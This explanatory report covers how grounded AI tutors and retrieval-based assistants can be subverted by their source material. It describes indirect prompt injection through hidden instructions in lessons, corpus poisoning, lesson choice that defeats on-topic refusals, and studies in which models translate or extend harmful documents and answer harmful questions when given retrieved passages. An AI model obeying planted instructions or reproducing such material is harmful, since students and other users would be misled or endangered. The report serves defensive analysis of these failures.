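# Hostile source material in AI tutors and retrieval-based assistants: how it works and how it is filtered

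## What is a grounded tutor, and who can choose what it reads?

A grounded tutor is a chat program for students that answers from a particular set of lesson materials. Its replies come from a language model, a program that writes text one word or piece of a word at a time. The materials may be the transcript of a lecture video, a textbook chapter, a teacher's slides or a file the student uploaded. Material given to a model along with the user's question is called grounding material, and a model that receives it is a grounded model. Company help desks, legal research tools and search engines that reply in full sentences often work the same way, which means that much of what is true of tutors also applies to them.

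Students and teachers have good reasons to want a grounded tutor. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's interviews with learners, and its workshops with learners and teachers, while it was building an AI tutor. The paper reports that learners wanted the tutor to have the same materials in front of it as they had. Workshop participants also found that tutors, human or artificial, often did not know the details of a particular syllabus or exam board. Universities have built their own tools of this kind. UC San Diego's *This Bespoke AI Tutor Helps Students Learn* (2025) describes a tutor that the university's researchers trained on the materials of particular courses, and trained never to simply give students the answer.

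The material a grounded tutor reads often comes from someone other than the company that runs the product or the student who asks the question. That supplier can cause a policy violation, either deliberately or by supplying a bad document without meaning harm. A policy violation is an output that the product's own rules forbid, such as dangerous instructions or an opinion stated as fact. It can happen even when the student's question looks ordinary.

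### How the prompt comes together

Each time a student sends a message, software around the model assembles one long text, the prompt, and the model writes a continuation of it. In a grounded tutor, the prompt has four parts. It starts with system instructions, which the developer writes in advance to describe how the tutor should behave, such as by giving hints before answers. The grounding material comes next, followed by the conversation so far and then the student's new question. LearnLM-Tutor, the model Google built from the interviews and workshops, used this order.

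All four parts reach the model as one sequence of text. A conventional program keeps its commands separate from its data, but a language model has only learned in training to give some parts of the sequence more authority than others. *LearnLM* (LearnLM Team, Google, 2024) says that in the Gemini models, system instructions take precedence over anything the user asks for later. Teachers and developers had told the team that they needed to rely on this, because an instruction such as "stay on topic" should hold even when a student tries to get round it. But this ranking applies to what developers and users write, and a lesson comes from neither. A good tutor has to use the facts in a lesson without following instructions in it, and it has to distinguish the two by reading the text.

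Prompts have a maximum length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and a long lesson or chat can exceed it. The software around LearnLM-Tutor always kept the system instructions whole. It gave the conversation a fixed token limit and dropped the oldest messages first. If the newest message was itself too long, the software shortened it by sentences and then by words. The lesson had a separate limit, and when a lesson exceeded it, the software divided the lesson into segments and picked those closest in meaning to the last few messages of the chat. It measured closeness with embeddings, lists of numbers that a second model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

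Jurenka and colleagues give safety as one reason for this arrangement. Without it, an enormous upload could push the tutor's rules out of the prompt. But the arrangement guarantees only that the rules are in the prompt. How closely the model follows them when a lesson conflicts with them depends on its training.

Picking segments by meaning is a small-scale example of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step picks passages from a collection, called the corpus, and puts them in the model's prompt. Longer documents are cut into chunks, passages that the software can search for and insert separately. The retriever ranks the chunks by relevance to the question and returns the top few. Google had tried this design with a single teacher's lectures before LearnLM-Tutor. ShiffBot, an experimental assistant for students of the programming teacher Daniel Shiffman, searched his video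 lectures for the relevant parts and sent students to those videos.

A fixed lesson is a single document that a teacher can read through before class. A retriever assembles a different set of chunks for each question, and nobody may ever have read that set together. An attacker has to get a fixed lesson chosen or edited to reach students through it, but with a retriever, one document among thousands may be enough if one of its chunks ranks near the top for the right question. Corpus poisoning means adding documents to a corpus so that the retriever finds them for chosen questions and the answers change.

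The designs overlap. When a lesson exceeded LearnLM-Tutor's length limit, the system treated it as a small corpus and searched it using the latest utterances in the chat, so the learner's own words helped determine what the model saw. A paragraph deep inside a long transcript would enter the prompt only when the conversation came near its subject, and a teacher who tested the tutor with a few general questions could easily miss it.

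### LearnLM-Tutor and HallMate

Google published its account of LearnLM-Tutor in May 2024. The model is now outdated, but few companies have described a grounded tutor in as much detail. It was a version of Gemini 1.0 trained further on teaching conversations, and it worked only in English text. Google wanted those conversations to refer to materials that the tutor and learner shared, mostly educational YouTube videos.

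Google tested LearnLM-Tutor with real students at Arizona State University, in Study Hall, a programme the university runs with YouTube and the educational video channel Crash Course. Study Hall has no entry requirements, and its learners have ranged in age from 14 to 72. Students of the introductory programming course could add the tutor to the Chrome browser as a chatbot called HallMate. On pages with a video lecture, the grounding material was the video's transcript, and the tutor could explain the lecture further or recommend related ones. On other pages, the grounding material was a set of course overviews, which the tutor could use to point students to the right unit, help them with homework in steps and advise them on planning their time. Students could change the grounding material only by opening a different page, and the people who made the course decided what material each page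 used.

Of the 113 students who signed up for HallMate, 74 used it. Google interviewed ten of these active users, and nine preferred it to the other help available, mainly because it replied at once. Five felt they had to check its answers or could not trust them. Three doubted they could go on learning to code without it. The sample is tiny, but both the doubt and the dependence are relevant to harm, because a beginner who relies on a tutor will find it hard to notice when its source is wrong.

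Google also states in the model card, the fact sheet that accompanies a model, that developers should use LearnLM-Tutor only on "high-quality learning materials". Google's accuracy tests met this condition. Participants chatted with the tutor about ten educational videos, and subject experts then checked the factual claims by searching the web. They could fully verify 93% of the LearnLM-Tutor messages that contained facts, compared with 96% for an ordinary Gemini 1.0 with a tutoring prompt, a difference that was not statistically significant. The tests did not measure how the tutor would handle an unsound video.

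### How staying on topic works, and whom it serves

Early in the project, the researchers wrote principles for AI tutors, one of which was to stay on the subject of the lesson. Workshop participants had said that this would help students concentrate. Google therefore trained LearnLM-Tutor to briefly refuse harmful requests unrelated to the learning goal and then return to the lesson.

To measure the skill, the team wrote 99 test questions, the largest set for any behaviour in their automatic tests. One asks which YouTube channel is the most popular. A second language model, the critic, read each reply and marked whether the tutor had treated the student as off topic. LearnLM-Tutor steered back to the lesson more reliably than the prompted Gemini 1.0. But the team had told the critic to ignore whether the student really was off topic and whether the reply was correct, helpful or safe. The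 score therefore reflects how readily the tutor treats a question as off topic, and its value as a safety measure depends on the lesson.

The critic's worked examples include the same question twice, asking how many phosphates there are in ATP (a molecule that cells use to carry energy). In one example the tutor answers it, and in the other the tutor asks the student what it has to do with the lesson. Either reply can be right, because whether a question is on topic depends on the lesson as well as the question.

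In an invented example, a student asks the tutor whether the country should lower the voting age to 16 while the open lesson is a video about loops in the programming language Python. The tutor briefly says it cannot help with that and returns to loops. If the lesson is instead a recorded speech by a campaigner for votes at 16, and the student, question, model and system instructions stay the same, the question is now about the lesson. The tutor should answer it, but the only detailed argument in its prompt is the campaigner's. Google's policies for LearnLM-Tutor asked for a neutral viewpoint and required the tutor to attribute opinions to their source with a precise reference, such as the minute of the video. The tutor follows these policies if it reports that the speaker wants the voting age lowered and cites where in the speech this is said. It violates them if it tells the student that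 16 is the right age, even though the student did nothing unusual to cause this.

Under the Python lesson, the tutor turned the question away as off-topic, so it didn't need the rule about opinions. Once someone changed the lesson, only that rule was left to prevent an answer. The same reasoning applies to subjects more dangerous than the voting age. If a lesson covers a hazardous procedure, questions about the procedure are on topic, and the tutor loses its simplest reason for refusing them.

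There is good evidence that the obstacle is useful. Google tested LearnLM-Tutor on RealToxicityPrompts, a public benchmark of sentence openings from the web that measures whether a model continues them with abusive or other toxic text. Without a lesson in the prompt, LearnLM-Tutor matched the published results of Gemini Pro. With a lesson, it did significantly better. Jurenka and colleagues explain that it could easily reject most of the queries as off topic, but they do not state the size of the gain. For a product like HallMate, where the university and its partners choose the lessons, a lesson in the prompt gives real protection without a separate list of forbidden subjects.

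The same explanation implies that the gain should shrink when the lesson covers the subject of the toxic queries. A tutor gives a bad answer only if it takes up a question and then handles it badly. Suppose, with invented figures, that under an ordinary lesson a tutor takes up 5 of every 100 toxic queries and answers one in ten of those badly. Then 0.5% of all the queries get a bad answer. Under a lesson on the subject of the queries, the same tutor might take up all 100. If it still failed on one in ten, 10% would get a bad answer, which is twenty times as many. The benchmark tested the tutor with lessons unrelated to the queries, whereas a hostile supplier would choose a related one.

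The strength of this argument depends on which defences remain once a question counts as on topic, and LearnLM-Tutor had several. Gemini 1.0 already had its own safety training, Google added more for the tutor, and the products around it filtered messages and materials. The tutor can therefore still refuse an on-topic question. A matching lesson removes one defence, and safety then depends on the others.

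Jurenka and colleagues report that Google's red teaming of LearnLM-Tutor, in which testers deliberately tried to make the model fail in order to find and fix the failures, covered the choice of lesson as well as the wording of questions. They call this crucial for a tutor that has learned to stay on topic. They also conclude that standard benchmarks are of limited use here, since a test of a grounded tutor has to include the material. The tutor's design implies that someone could attack it through the choice of material, but they publish no attack success rate (the share of attempts that produce the outcome the attacker wanted) for such attacks, so how often they would succeed is unknown.

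### What has become of LearnLM

Google built one idea of good teaching into LearnLM-Tutor but soon gave up that approach. After May 2024 the company heard from schools, education companies and public agencies, whose needs varied so much that the right behaviour in one classroom could be wrong in another. The LearnLM Team concluded that the developer or teacher should specify the behaviour. They trained a new model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, to follow teaching instructions in the system prompt, and mixed its training data into Gemini's own so that the main models would learn the same skill.

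In May 2025, Gomes (2025) announced in *Learn in newer, deeper ways with Gemini* that Google was putting LearnLM, until then a separate model, directly into its general model, Gemini 2.5. Developers who look for LearnLM today in AI Studio, Google's site for trying out models, find only a short notice. Google's *LearnLM*, last updated in April 2026, explains that the model no longer has its own listing and has been part of Gemini since the 2.5 series.

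In 2024 Google trained one tutor to keep to its lesson. Now a builder can choose whether to include "stay on topic" in the system instructions, and a tutor without that instruction may discuss whatever a student brings. The person who writes the instructions often uploads the files too, and so can decide both what the lesson is and how strictly the tutor keeps to it.

Google's published results for the later system are encouraging about ordinary use. The company tested LearnLM in chat-based mathematics tutoring at the education firm Eedi, where experienced teachers supervised it. Google reports factual errors in 0.1% of the messages. Students who had short sessions with it were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve new problems on later topics than students who worked with human tutors alone. Google also says that Gemini's safety policies come with evaluations and red teaming specific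 to education. The Eedi result is little evidence of how the system handles hostile material, because teachers supervised the tutoring, and most students who open a notebook at home have no teacher watching.

### Who supplies the material

Students could not add documents to HallMate, but they can add them to Google's current products. NotebookLM, since renamed Gemini Notebook, answers from sources the user uploads, and Gomes announced the same ability for Learn About, an experimental study tool that Google was then opening to teenagers. A student can therefore upload a file on a forbidden subject and make it the lesson in a few seconds. HallMate's on-topic rule made it harder for students to misuse the tutor, but such a rule permits a forbidden subject if the student has made that subject the lesson.

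Teachers supply material to whole classes. Google (2025) let them create notebooks and Gems in Google Classroom, its coursework software, and share them with students as a class resource or as part of an assignment. A Gem is a saved version of the Gemini assistant with its own instructions and files. Students can use what the teacher assigns or create personal versions, according to Google's help page for students. From April 2026, Google (2026) let students edit the source materials of class notebooks they make themselves, and they kept access to their teachers' notebooks. According to eWeek's *Gemini Study Notebooks Are Coming to Google Classroom* (2026), Google began releasing study notebooks worldwide in June to adults with personal accounts, and expected to open them within weeks to school accounts, including those of pupils under 18.

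Some material comes from people neither the teacher nor the student has met. Chrome Unboxed reported that teachers can attach public notebooks made by others, with examples that include material from OpenStax, a publisher of free textbooks. A notebook from a known textbook publisher is probably safer than one a teacher puts together in a hurry. But teachers can attach notebooks from less careful authors in the same way, and the decision to attach one may be the only review it gets.

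Uploaded files also often remain in a tool after they have served their original purpose. Google says on its help page for teachers that existing Gems in Classroom will become "skills" in the Gemini app and keep their instructions and uploaded files. The new skills start as drafts, and someone has to turn each one on manually. A careful teacher can review the files at that point, but any old file that nobody checks will carry over unchanged.

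The table sets out the people who can supply material to a grounded tutor and the interests at stake.

| Supplier | What this person can change | What this person may want | Who suffers the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | Own uploads and notebooks; which lesson is open | An answer that the tutor would otherwise refuse; a way round the rule against giving away solutions | Outsiders, if the answer helps to hurt someone; the learner; the school and the company behind the product |
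| Teacher, or builder of a shared assistant | The system instructions and the files behind a tool that many students use | Usually good teaching; sometimes to press an opinion or promote a product | Every student who uses the tool, children among them |
| Outside author of a text, video or public notebook | The wording of a source that other people choose for themselves | Readers, sales, political influence, mischief | Teachers and learners who trusted the source |
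| Anyone who can write to the corpus (a shared drive, a wiki, the open web) | Chunks that the retriever may place in a prompt | To change the answers to chosen questions | Learners whose questions match the planted text; the owner of the corpus |

Unlike the other suppliers, a learner who uploads a hostile file on purpose is both the attacker and the user, which affects every defence. The learner knows what is in the file and wants the answer, so an on-screen warning won't help. The system can only refuse the file or refuse the answer, to protect other people or the learner. In the other rows of the table, the learner is usually a victim who would welcome a warning.

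The rows can also overlap in a single case. When a student downloads revision notes from a website and uploads them in good faith, the student appears to be the supplier, but the notes' author decided what they contain. A product that trusts uploads on the assumption that its users wrote them will therefore also trust text written by a stranger.

Someone with little control over an assistant can still reach many of its users. The builder of a shared assistant has the most control, because system instructions outrank what students type. Someone who edits a page in a large corpus has very little control and cannot be sure that the retriever will ever select the page, but it may keep influencing answers for people the editor doesn't know until someone removes it.

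### What can be wrong with a document

Bad material need not look bad. Consider a history lesson on the French Revolution and four ways in which a supplier might spoil it.

The lesson might contain harmful content, meaning text that would break the product's rules if the tutor wrote it, such as working directions for a weapon of the period. The tutor can then do damage through ordinary services such as summarising, translating or simplifying. This kind of hostile material is the easiest to recognise because the offending words are on the page, where a guardrail can detect them. A guardrail is a separate classifier or rule that labels a model's inputs, sources or outputs as allowed or not. It can also wrongly block lessons on the Terror because they describe executions. Such errors are a serious defect for a history teacher, and they raise the guardrail's false positive rate, the share of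 acceptable items it blocks.

A document may contain nothing objectionable and still shift the model's behaviour. A respectable chapter on the politics of 1793 makes a question about political violence on topic, as the campaigner's speech did for the voting age, while a chapter on fractions would not. Inspecting the chapter alone will not reveal the problem, because it arises only when the chapter is combined with a question that nobody has asked yet when the filter runs.

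Source material can also be false without appearing toxic or dangerous. Someone might change the date of the storming of the Bastille to 1799, or attribute an invented speech to Robespierre. The more closely a tutor follows its source, the more reliably it teaches the error. Catching the error requires knowledge from outside the lesson, which the students most likely to use the tutor don't yet have.

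Finally, the lesson might contain hidden instructions to the model, unrelated to the French Revolution, such as to recommend a certain website in every answer or to pass private information to an outsider. An indirect prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows instructions in the material it reads as if they came from its user. The author can put the instructions where people seldom look, such as in tiny type or at the end of a long appendix, so the teacher who attaches the document may see only a sound account of 1789.

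## What does a model do when asked for ordinary help with a harmful document?

Suppose a student asks a chat program to translate a pasted leaflet that recruits for a violent movement. Translation is a permitted service, but a faithful translation would be a recruiting leaflet in another language. A model that checks only the request would miss this harm, because it comes from the document.

*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes harmful tasks from harmless ones. A harmful task, such as explaining how to build a bomb, has a purpose that breaks the rules whatever document comes with it. A harmless task, such as translating or summarising, seems acceptable if the document is ignored. Users can attach harmful content to either kind of task. The researchers measured how often models carry out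 a harmless task on such content and produce harmful text as a result.

They expected models to do this often because of how models learn to refuse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. If nearly all the dangerous examples in those comparisons are dangerous questions, a model can do well in training by recognising them. It gets little practice at stopping halfway through a permitted job because of what the source text contains. It also learns that a good translation keeps everything in the original, which makes it more likely to carry on.

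Chu and colleagues looked for such practice in hh-rlhf, a large public set of human comparisons released by Anthropic. They read 500 samples and found none that resembled translation. This is weak evidence about current models, because the set dates from 2022 and companies now rarely publish their training data. The researchers' experiments provide better evidence.

### The documents and the tasks

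The team used an uncensored language model, one trained to comply with any request, to write the harmful documents. The model first wrote 100 harmful questions in each of ten categories. The team removed near-duplicates and poor questions, kept 50 per category, and had the model write five answers to each. OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that labels text by type of harm, flagged 1,357 of the 2,500 answers as harmful, and these became the test documents. They average about 311 tokens, or a few paragraphs. Two people read a sample of 400 and agreed that all were harmful.

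The ten categories cover harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and some are subdivided by threats, instructions, intent or graphic detail. Self-harm accounts for 580 of the entries. No category covers weapons or crime, even though the paper opens with an example of translating nuclear bomb instructions. The closest category is instructions for self-harm. The experiment is therefore better evidence about hateful, violent and sexual text than about dangerous technical knowledge.

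Synthetic documents might also differ from what people upload, so the researchers took harmful posts from the web forum 4chan, had uncensored models rewrite them, and kept 184 pairs in which the rewritten version was still harmful. The nine models behaved almost identically on both versions. GPT-5.2, for example, averaged 3.27 harmful responses per real post and 3.20 per rewritten one. Machine wording therefore makes little difference, but the test doesn't establish that answers an uncensored model writes from scratch resemble the pamphlets, articles and textbook pages that reach a tutor. Chu and colleagues also advise caution about the absolute rates, because real requests may differ from theirs in tone, length and intent.

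Each model performed nine tasks on every entry, producing 12,213 responses per model. The researchers grouped the tasks by how much each depends on the supplied text. Translating, polishing and summarising depend on it almost entirely. Extending a text, writing a story from it and explaining it with examples draw on both the text and the model's own knowledge. The last group was meant to draw mostly on the model's knowledge: writing posts about an invented ethnic group in the document's style, writing posts about such a group on the document's topic, and suggesting ways to spread the document's ideas to the public.

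"Harmless" is a generous label for the last group, because the definition is based on the task alone and ignores the document. Advice on publicising a document is harmless if the document is about recycling, but few people would call it harmless if they knew the document was hateful.

### How the nine models did

The study uses two main measures. The first is how many of the nine tasks led to a harmful response for a given harmful entry. The second is the fraction of entries tried that led to a harmful response for a given task. The table gives each model's average on both.

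| Model | Developer | Harmful responses per entry, out of 9 | Average harmful response rate per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI | 4.035 | 0.448 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 3.942 | 0.438 |
| Vicuna | LMSYS | 3.868 | 0.432 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 3.498 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 3.195 | 0.355 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 1.905 | 0.217 |
| Gemma | Google | 1.061 | 0.118 |
| Llama 2 | Meta | 0.680 | 0.087 |
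| Llama 3 | Meta | 0.178 | 0.043 |

Only Qwen3, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 date from 2025, and the other six models are now of historical interest. Even the newer three are no longer current. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 models in November 2026. The two figures for Llama 3 are inconsistent, since 0.178 out of nine is a rate of about 0.02 and the paper gives 0.043. Llama 3 has the lowest score on either figure.

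All three 2025 models gave harmful responses on more than a third of attempts, and GPT-5.2 did so more often than the older GPT-4 Turbo. Chu and colleagues conclude that safety of this kind doesn't necessarily improve as companies update their models. They also found that the rate of harmful responses rose slightly between successive versions of GPT-4 Turbo, and between two of the three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo they tested.

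Harmful responses varied widely by type of content, averaging 4.813 per entry for graphic violence and 0.883 for hate across the nine models. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 7.194 on graphic violence but only 0.613 on instructions for self-harm. This affects how alarming its total is, because the model often processed descriptions of injury but seldom processed directions for causing it. GPT-5.2 showed a weaker form of the same pattern, averaging 7.250 on violence and 2.938 on self-harm instructions.

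The next table gives the averages by task. Its last column is a groundedness score from 1 to 5, which estimates how much of a harmful response came from the supplied text. A small language model, Mistral 7B, assigned the scores.

| Task | Harmful response rate, average of nine models | Groundedness of the harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Translate | 0.512 | 4.939 |
| Summarise | 0.400 | 4.960 |
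| Explain with examples | 0.352 | 4.935 |
| Write a story | 0.325 | 4.751 |
| Polish | 0.319 | 4.941 |
| Extend | 0.268 | 4.835 |
| Suggest ways to spread it | 0.145 | 4.647 |
| Write posts in its style | 0.095 | 3.020 |
| Write posts on its topic | 0.071 | 3.187 |

Translation led to harmful responses most often, at rates of 0.956 for Qwen3 and 0.614 for Gemini 3 Pro. Groundedness scores were close to 5 for most tasks, so the harmful text was mostly the user's own in another form. The main exception was Gemini 3 Pro's style writing, which had a harmful response rate of 0.414 but a groundedness score of only 1.779, so the model was writing new abusive posts and taking little more than the tone from the source. GPT-5.2's harmful response rate on that task was 0.052.

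The groundedness scores may not reflect everything the models added. A model asked to extend a text should add to it, yet the harmful extensions averaged 4.835 for groundedness. Either the models added little or the scorer failed to detect what they added.

The Moderation API both selected the entries and judged the responses. Since it had already flagged every source text, it would probably flag a faithful translation too, so the translation rate roughly measures how often the model translated the text. Chu and colleagues compared the API's labels with human labels on 600 responses, and they agreed 81% of the time. At that level of agreement, the order of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could be wrong, but the gap between Qwen3 and Llama 3 is far too large to be explained by labeling errors. The API's labels are also based only on the text, so a translation gets the same label whether the reader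 is a propagandist or a police officer.

### What changed the models' behaviour

The researchers then varied one condition at a time to see what made harmful responses more or less common. They report these experiments, called ablations, only for the six older models. The experiments used the 94 hate entries, and people labelled the responses by hand.

Telling the models to check whether the supplied text broke the rules before translating it had the largest effect. Five of the six models then gave harmful responses to fewer than 5% of the entries, and the rate for the sixth, GPT-3.5 Turbo, fell by 72.3 percentage points to 27.7%. Every model acted on its own judgement more than 93.5% of the time, refusing entries it judged harmful and translating those it judged acceptable. Telling the models to skip the check made little difference, except for GPT-4 Turbo, whose rate of harmful responses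 rose by 23.4 percentage points. Most of the models could apparently recognise harmful content but did not normally check for it, which fits the explanation based on training.

This result does not show that a checking instruction would work well in a tutor. Every document in the test was harmful, so a model that refused everything would have had a perfect score. The experiment therefore provides no false positive rate, which matters because a tutor should be able to discuss a slur in a novel. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that training models to stop could make them refuse acceptable work, such as explaining what a discriminatory term means.

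In another ablation relevant to grounded tutors, the researchers asked models for posts about a fictional character, based either on the supplied text alone or on the text and the model's own knowledge. Llama 2 and Llama 3 produced nothing harmful either way. The other four produced more harmful posts when restricted to the text, with increases ranging from 0.085 for Gemma to 0.319 for GPT-4 Turbo. Chu and colleagues suggest that models filter their own knowledge more strictly than text from a user. Another possible explanation is that a model's own knowledge dilutes the source, since the harmful posts were much less grounded in the text when the model could draw on both. Whatever the cause, telling these four models to answer only from the source made them repeat more harmful material, although the same instruction keeps a tutor faithful to a good lesson.

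The test documents in the main experiment were harmful throughout, whereas a textbook chapter might contain one bad page. The researchers therefore built longer texts out of harmful and harmless passages. Gemma, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo were more likely to give a harmful translation when a tenth of the text was harmful than when all of it was, with increases of between 0.289 and 0.489. The position of the harmful passage also mattered, and in one arrangement Llama 3 gave harmful translations of 80% of the texts. In the main experiment, it had averaged only 0.021 harmful responses per hate entry across all nine tasks. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the later test used shortened entries and human labels, but Llama 3's low average does seem to depend on documents being obviously harmful throughout. Mixing in harmless text also weakened several of the external guardrails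 the researchers tried.

Input length had little effect on most models, although Llama 2 and Llama 3 became less reliable as the input approached its maximum size. Models detected hateful content more easily when the passages varied. GPT-4 Turbo's rate was 0.30 lower when a text contained five different hateful passages than when it repeated one passage five times.

### Should the model stop?

Chu and colleagues count every harmful response as a failure, because they think a morally aware person who discovered such material would stop work. Their example is a professional translator, and they cite the code of ethics of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters, which they say requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest. They also mention a man convicted of supporting Al Qaeda, whose activities included translating extremist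 books and videos for a website.

These examples support a narrower rule than the one the study applies. The man in the criminal case was translating for a website that spread the material. A court interpreter may have to translate the same books for a jury, and a historian may translate them for a collection of sources. A moderator has to understand a post to decide whether to remove it, and a journalist investigating a movement has to read what it publishes. In all these cases the text is equally harmful and the translation is useful, but the purpose differs, and a model can often only guess what it is.

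OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, has rules on ordinary help with harmful documents. FavTutor, describing the 2024 version, lists translating, paraphrasing, summarising and classifying as an exception to the content rules. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version allowed models to transform restricted content, such as hazardous information and sensitive personal data, if the user had supplied it. It allowed the same for gore and erotica, but never for sexual content involving minors. According to 24 Канал's *ChatGPT станет другим*, a news report on that version, a model may, for example, translate a text about controlled substances but may not generate new material on the subject.

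OpenAI revised the Spec again on October 29, 2026. None of the changes listed in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) concerns transformation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the most serious prohibitions unchanged. The transformation exception has therefore probably survived, though neither account confirms it.

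If OpenAI's rule is right, many of the responses the study counts as failures are correct behaviour. Based on the average rates, translating, polishing and summarising produced about half of all the harmful responses. GPT-4 Turbo came out shortly before OpenAI published its first Spec in May 2024, so part of the apparent decline from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2 may reflect what OpenAI wanted. It is uncertain how large that part is, because OpenAI admits that its models do not fully follow the Spec.

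The deeper disagreement is about whether models should make ethical judgements themselves. Chu and colleagues want models to judge content ethically, perhaps by consulting a professional code before they translate. OpenAI argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that models should follow a published order of authority and not judge for themselves what is good for society. OpenAI (2025) still forbids any use of its models to facilitate terrorism or the creation of biological or nuclear weapons, and neither users nor developers can override its highest-level rules.

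The argument for letting a model transform a harmful document is that the user already has the text, so refusing protects nobody. This is convincing for a summary of a hateful article in the user's own language. It is weaker for translation, because someone who can't read a set of instructions doesn't yet have what they contain, and the translation may also reach people who could never have used the original. A better test is what the reply lets people do that they couldn't do before. By this test, polishing a private note usually makes little difference, while translating usable weapon instructions can do serious harm even if the model adds nothing. Extending a text adds another risk, because the model may supply a missing step or a more persuasive argument.

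### Explaining and quizzing on an extremist text

In an invented example, a history teacher gives a class a fascist pamphlet from the 1930s that blames a minority for unemployment. A pupil asks the AI tutor to explain it. If the tutor refuses, the lesson fails, and the pupil may look for an explanation from people who agree with the pamphlet. A useful answer summarizes the pamphlet's claims, attributes them to its author, and explains who wrote it, whom it was meant to persuade and which claims were false.

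That answer adds a good deal to the source, so a rule against adding anything would be wrong for a tutor. A tutor should instead avoid additions that make the pamphlet more effective, such as a new argument for its thesis or a version aimed at a minority in the pupil's own town. Gemini 3 Pro's results on style writing show that at least one recent model would sometimes produce such text. A request to explain with examples could also produce it, if the tutor invents new examples that support the claims instead of giving examples of how the propaganda worked.

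A quiz can mislead students even when every word comes from the source, because its answer key presents the answers as true. If the tutor asks who caused the unemployment and marks the pamphlet's answer as correct, it teaches the accusation as fact. It can instead ask whom the pamphlet blames, or what evidence its author left out. The attribution rule in Google's policies for LearnLM-Tutor would require the same care. A groundedness score wouldn't detect the problem, because the bad quiz is fully grounded in the pamphlet.

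If the pamphlet also has an appendix on making a weapon, the tutor can explain why the movement printed it but decline to translate or simplify the steps or test the pupil on them, since drilling someone on a procedure helps them carry it out. It can still help with the rest of the document. The checking instruction from the ablations could be useful if the tutor uses what it notices to decide how to answer each part, but Chu and colleagues tested it only as a way of deciding whether to do the task at all.

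OpenAI's exception also fits a tutor less well than a general assistant, because it covers content the user supplied. The pupil did not choose the pamphlet and may not have read it, so they may first meet its argument in the tutor's summary. The pupil may also be a child. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that their developmental needs differ from adults'. A tutor for that age group may have good reason to paraphrase a graphic passage that it would translate in full for a historian.

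## Do source documents make a model more willing to answer harmful questions?

Suppose a student asks a tutor for a guide to escaping the police in a car chase. Chu and colleagues studied harmless tasks on harmful documents, but here the request itself breaks the rules, and a well-trained model usually refuses it when given no source documents. Adding harmless documents would seem unlikely to change that, because an encyclopedia article on car chases contains no advice for fugitives and the developer can tell the model to use nothing else.

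Several research teams have tested this since 2025. They agree that models answer far more harmful questions when the documents contain the answer, but disagree about whether documents on the same topic that don't contain it also have an effect. This matters when choosing defences, because a filter that removes only harmful documents leaves the harmless ones on the topic in place.

### Eleven models with Wikipedia passages

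An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions from public test sets, covering 16 kinds of risk, from malware to unlicensed legal advice. The team split English Wikipedia into about 20 million passages and added nothing to it. For each question, they used BM25, a retriever that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, to pick five passages.

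Each model answered every question first without documents, then with the five passages and an instruction to use only those. A third setting also let the model use its own knowledge, which made almost no difference. Llama Guard 2, a guardrail from Meta, judged whether each answer was unsafe.

Eight of the eleven models became markedly less safe when given documents. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents and 9.2% with them. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for each model. Its last column combines the previous two columns, using the shares of harmless and harmful passage sets explained below.

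| Model | No documents | All five passages harmless | At least one passage harmful | Overall with passages (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 7.8 | 26.1 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 | 9.2 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5 | 2.7 | 11.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 | 2.9 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5 | 11.7 | 49.2 | 13.7 |
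| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 | 12.8 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 8.7 | 19.9 | 60.3 | 22.0 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 | 37.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 | 38.8 |

Newer models have replaced all eleven, so the rates are out of date. The comparison still shows that a low rate without documents doesn't guarantee a low rate with them. Llama-3-8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were equally safe without documents, but with them Llama-3-8B gave about nine times as many unsafe answers as Claude.

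### How much harmful passages explain

To test whether dangerous information in Wikipedia explained the unsafe answers, An and colleagues checked each set of five retrieved passages. Only 5.3% of the sets were harmful, mostly on questions about malware. A set counted as harmful if at least one passage contained a harmful answer to the question. Two language models had to agree on the label, and the researchers then corrected false alarms by hand.

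Out of 1,000 questions put to Llama-3-8B, about 947 would come with harmless passages, and the model would answer 7.9% of those unsafely, or about 75. The other 53 would come with a harmful passage, and the model would answer 31.5% of those unsafely, or about 17. The total would be roughly 92 unsafe answers (9.2%), about 82% of them following harmless passages.

A harmful passage therefore made an unsafe answer about four times as likely, but such passages were too rare to explain most of the rise. If a perfect filter had replaced every harmful set with a harmless one, and the model had responded as it did to the other harmless sets, its rate of unsafe answers would have fallen only from 9.2% to 7.9%.

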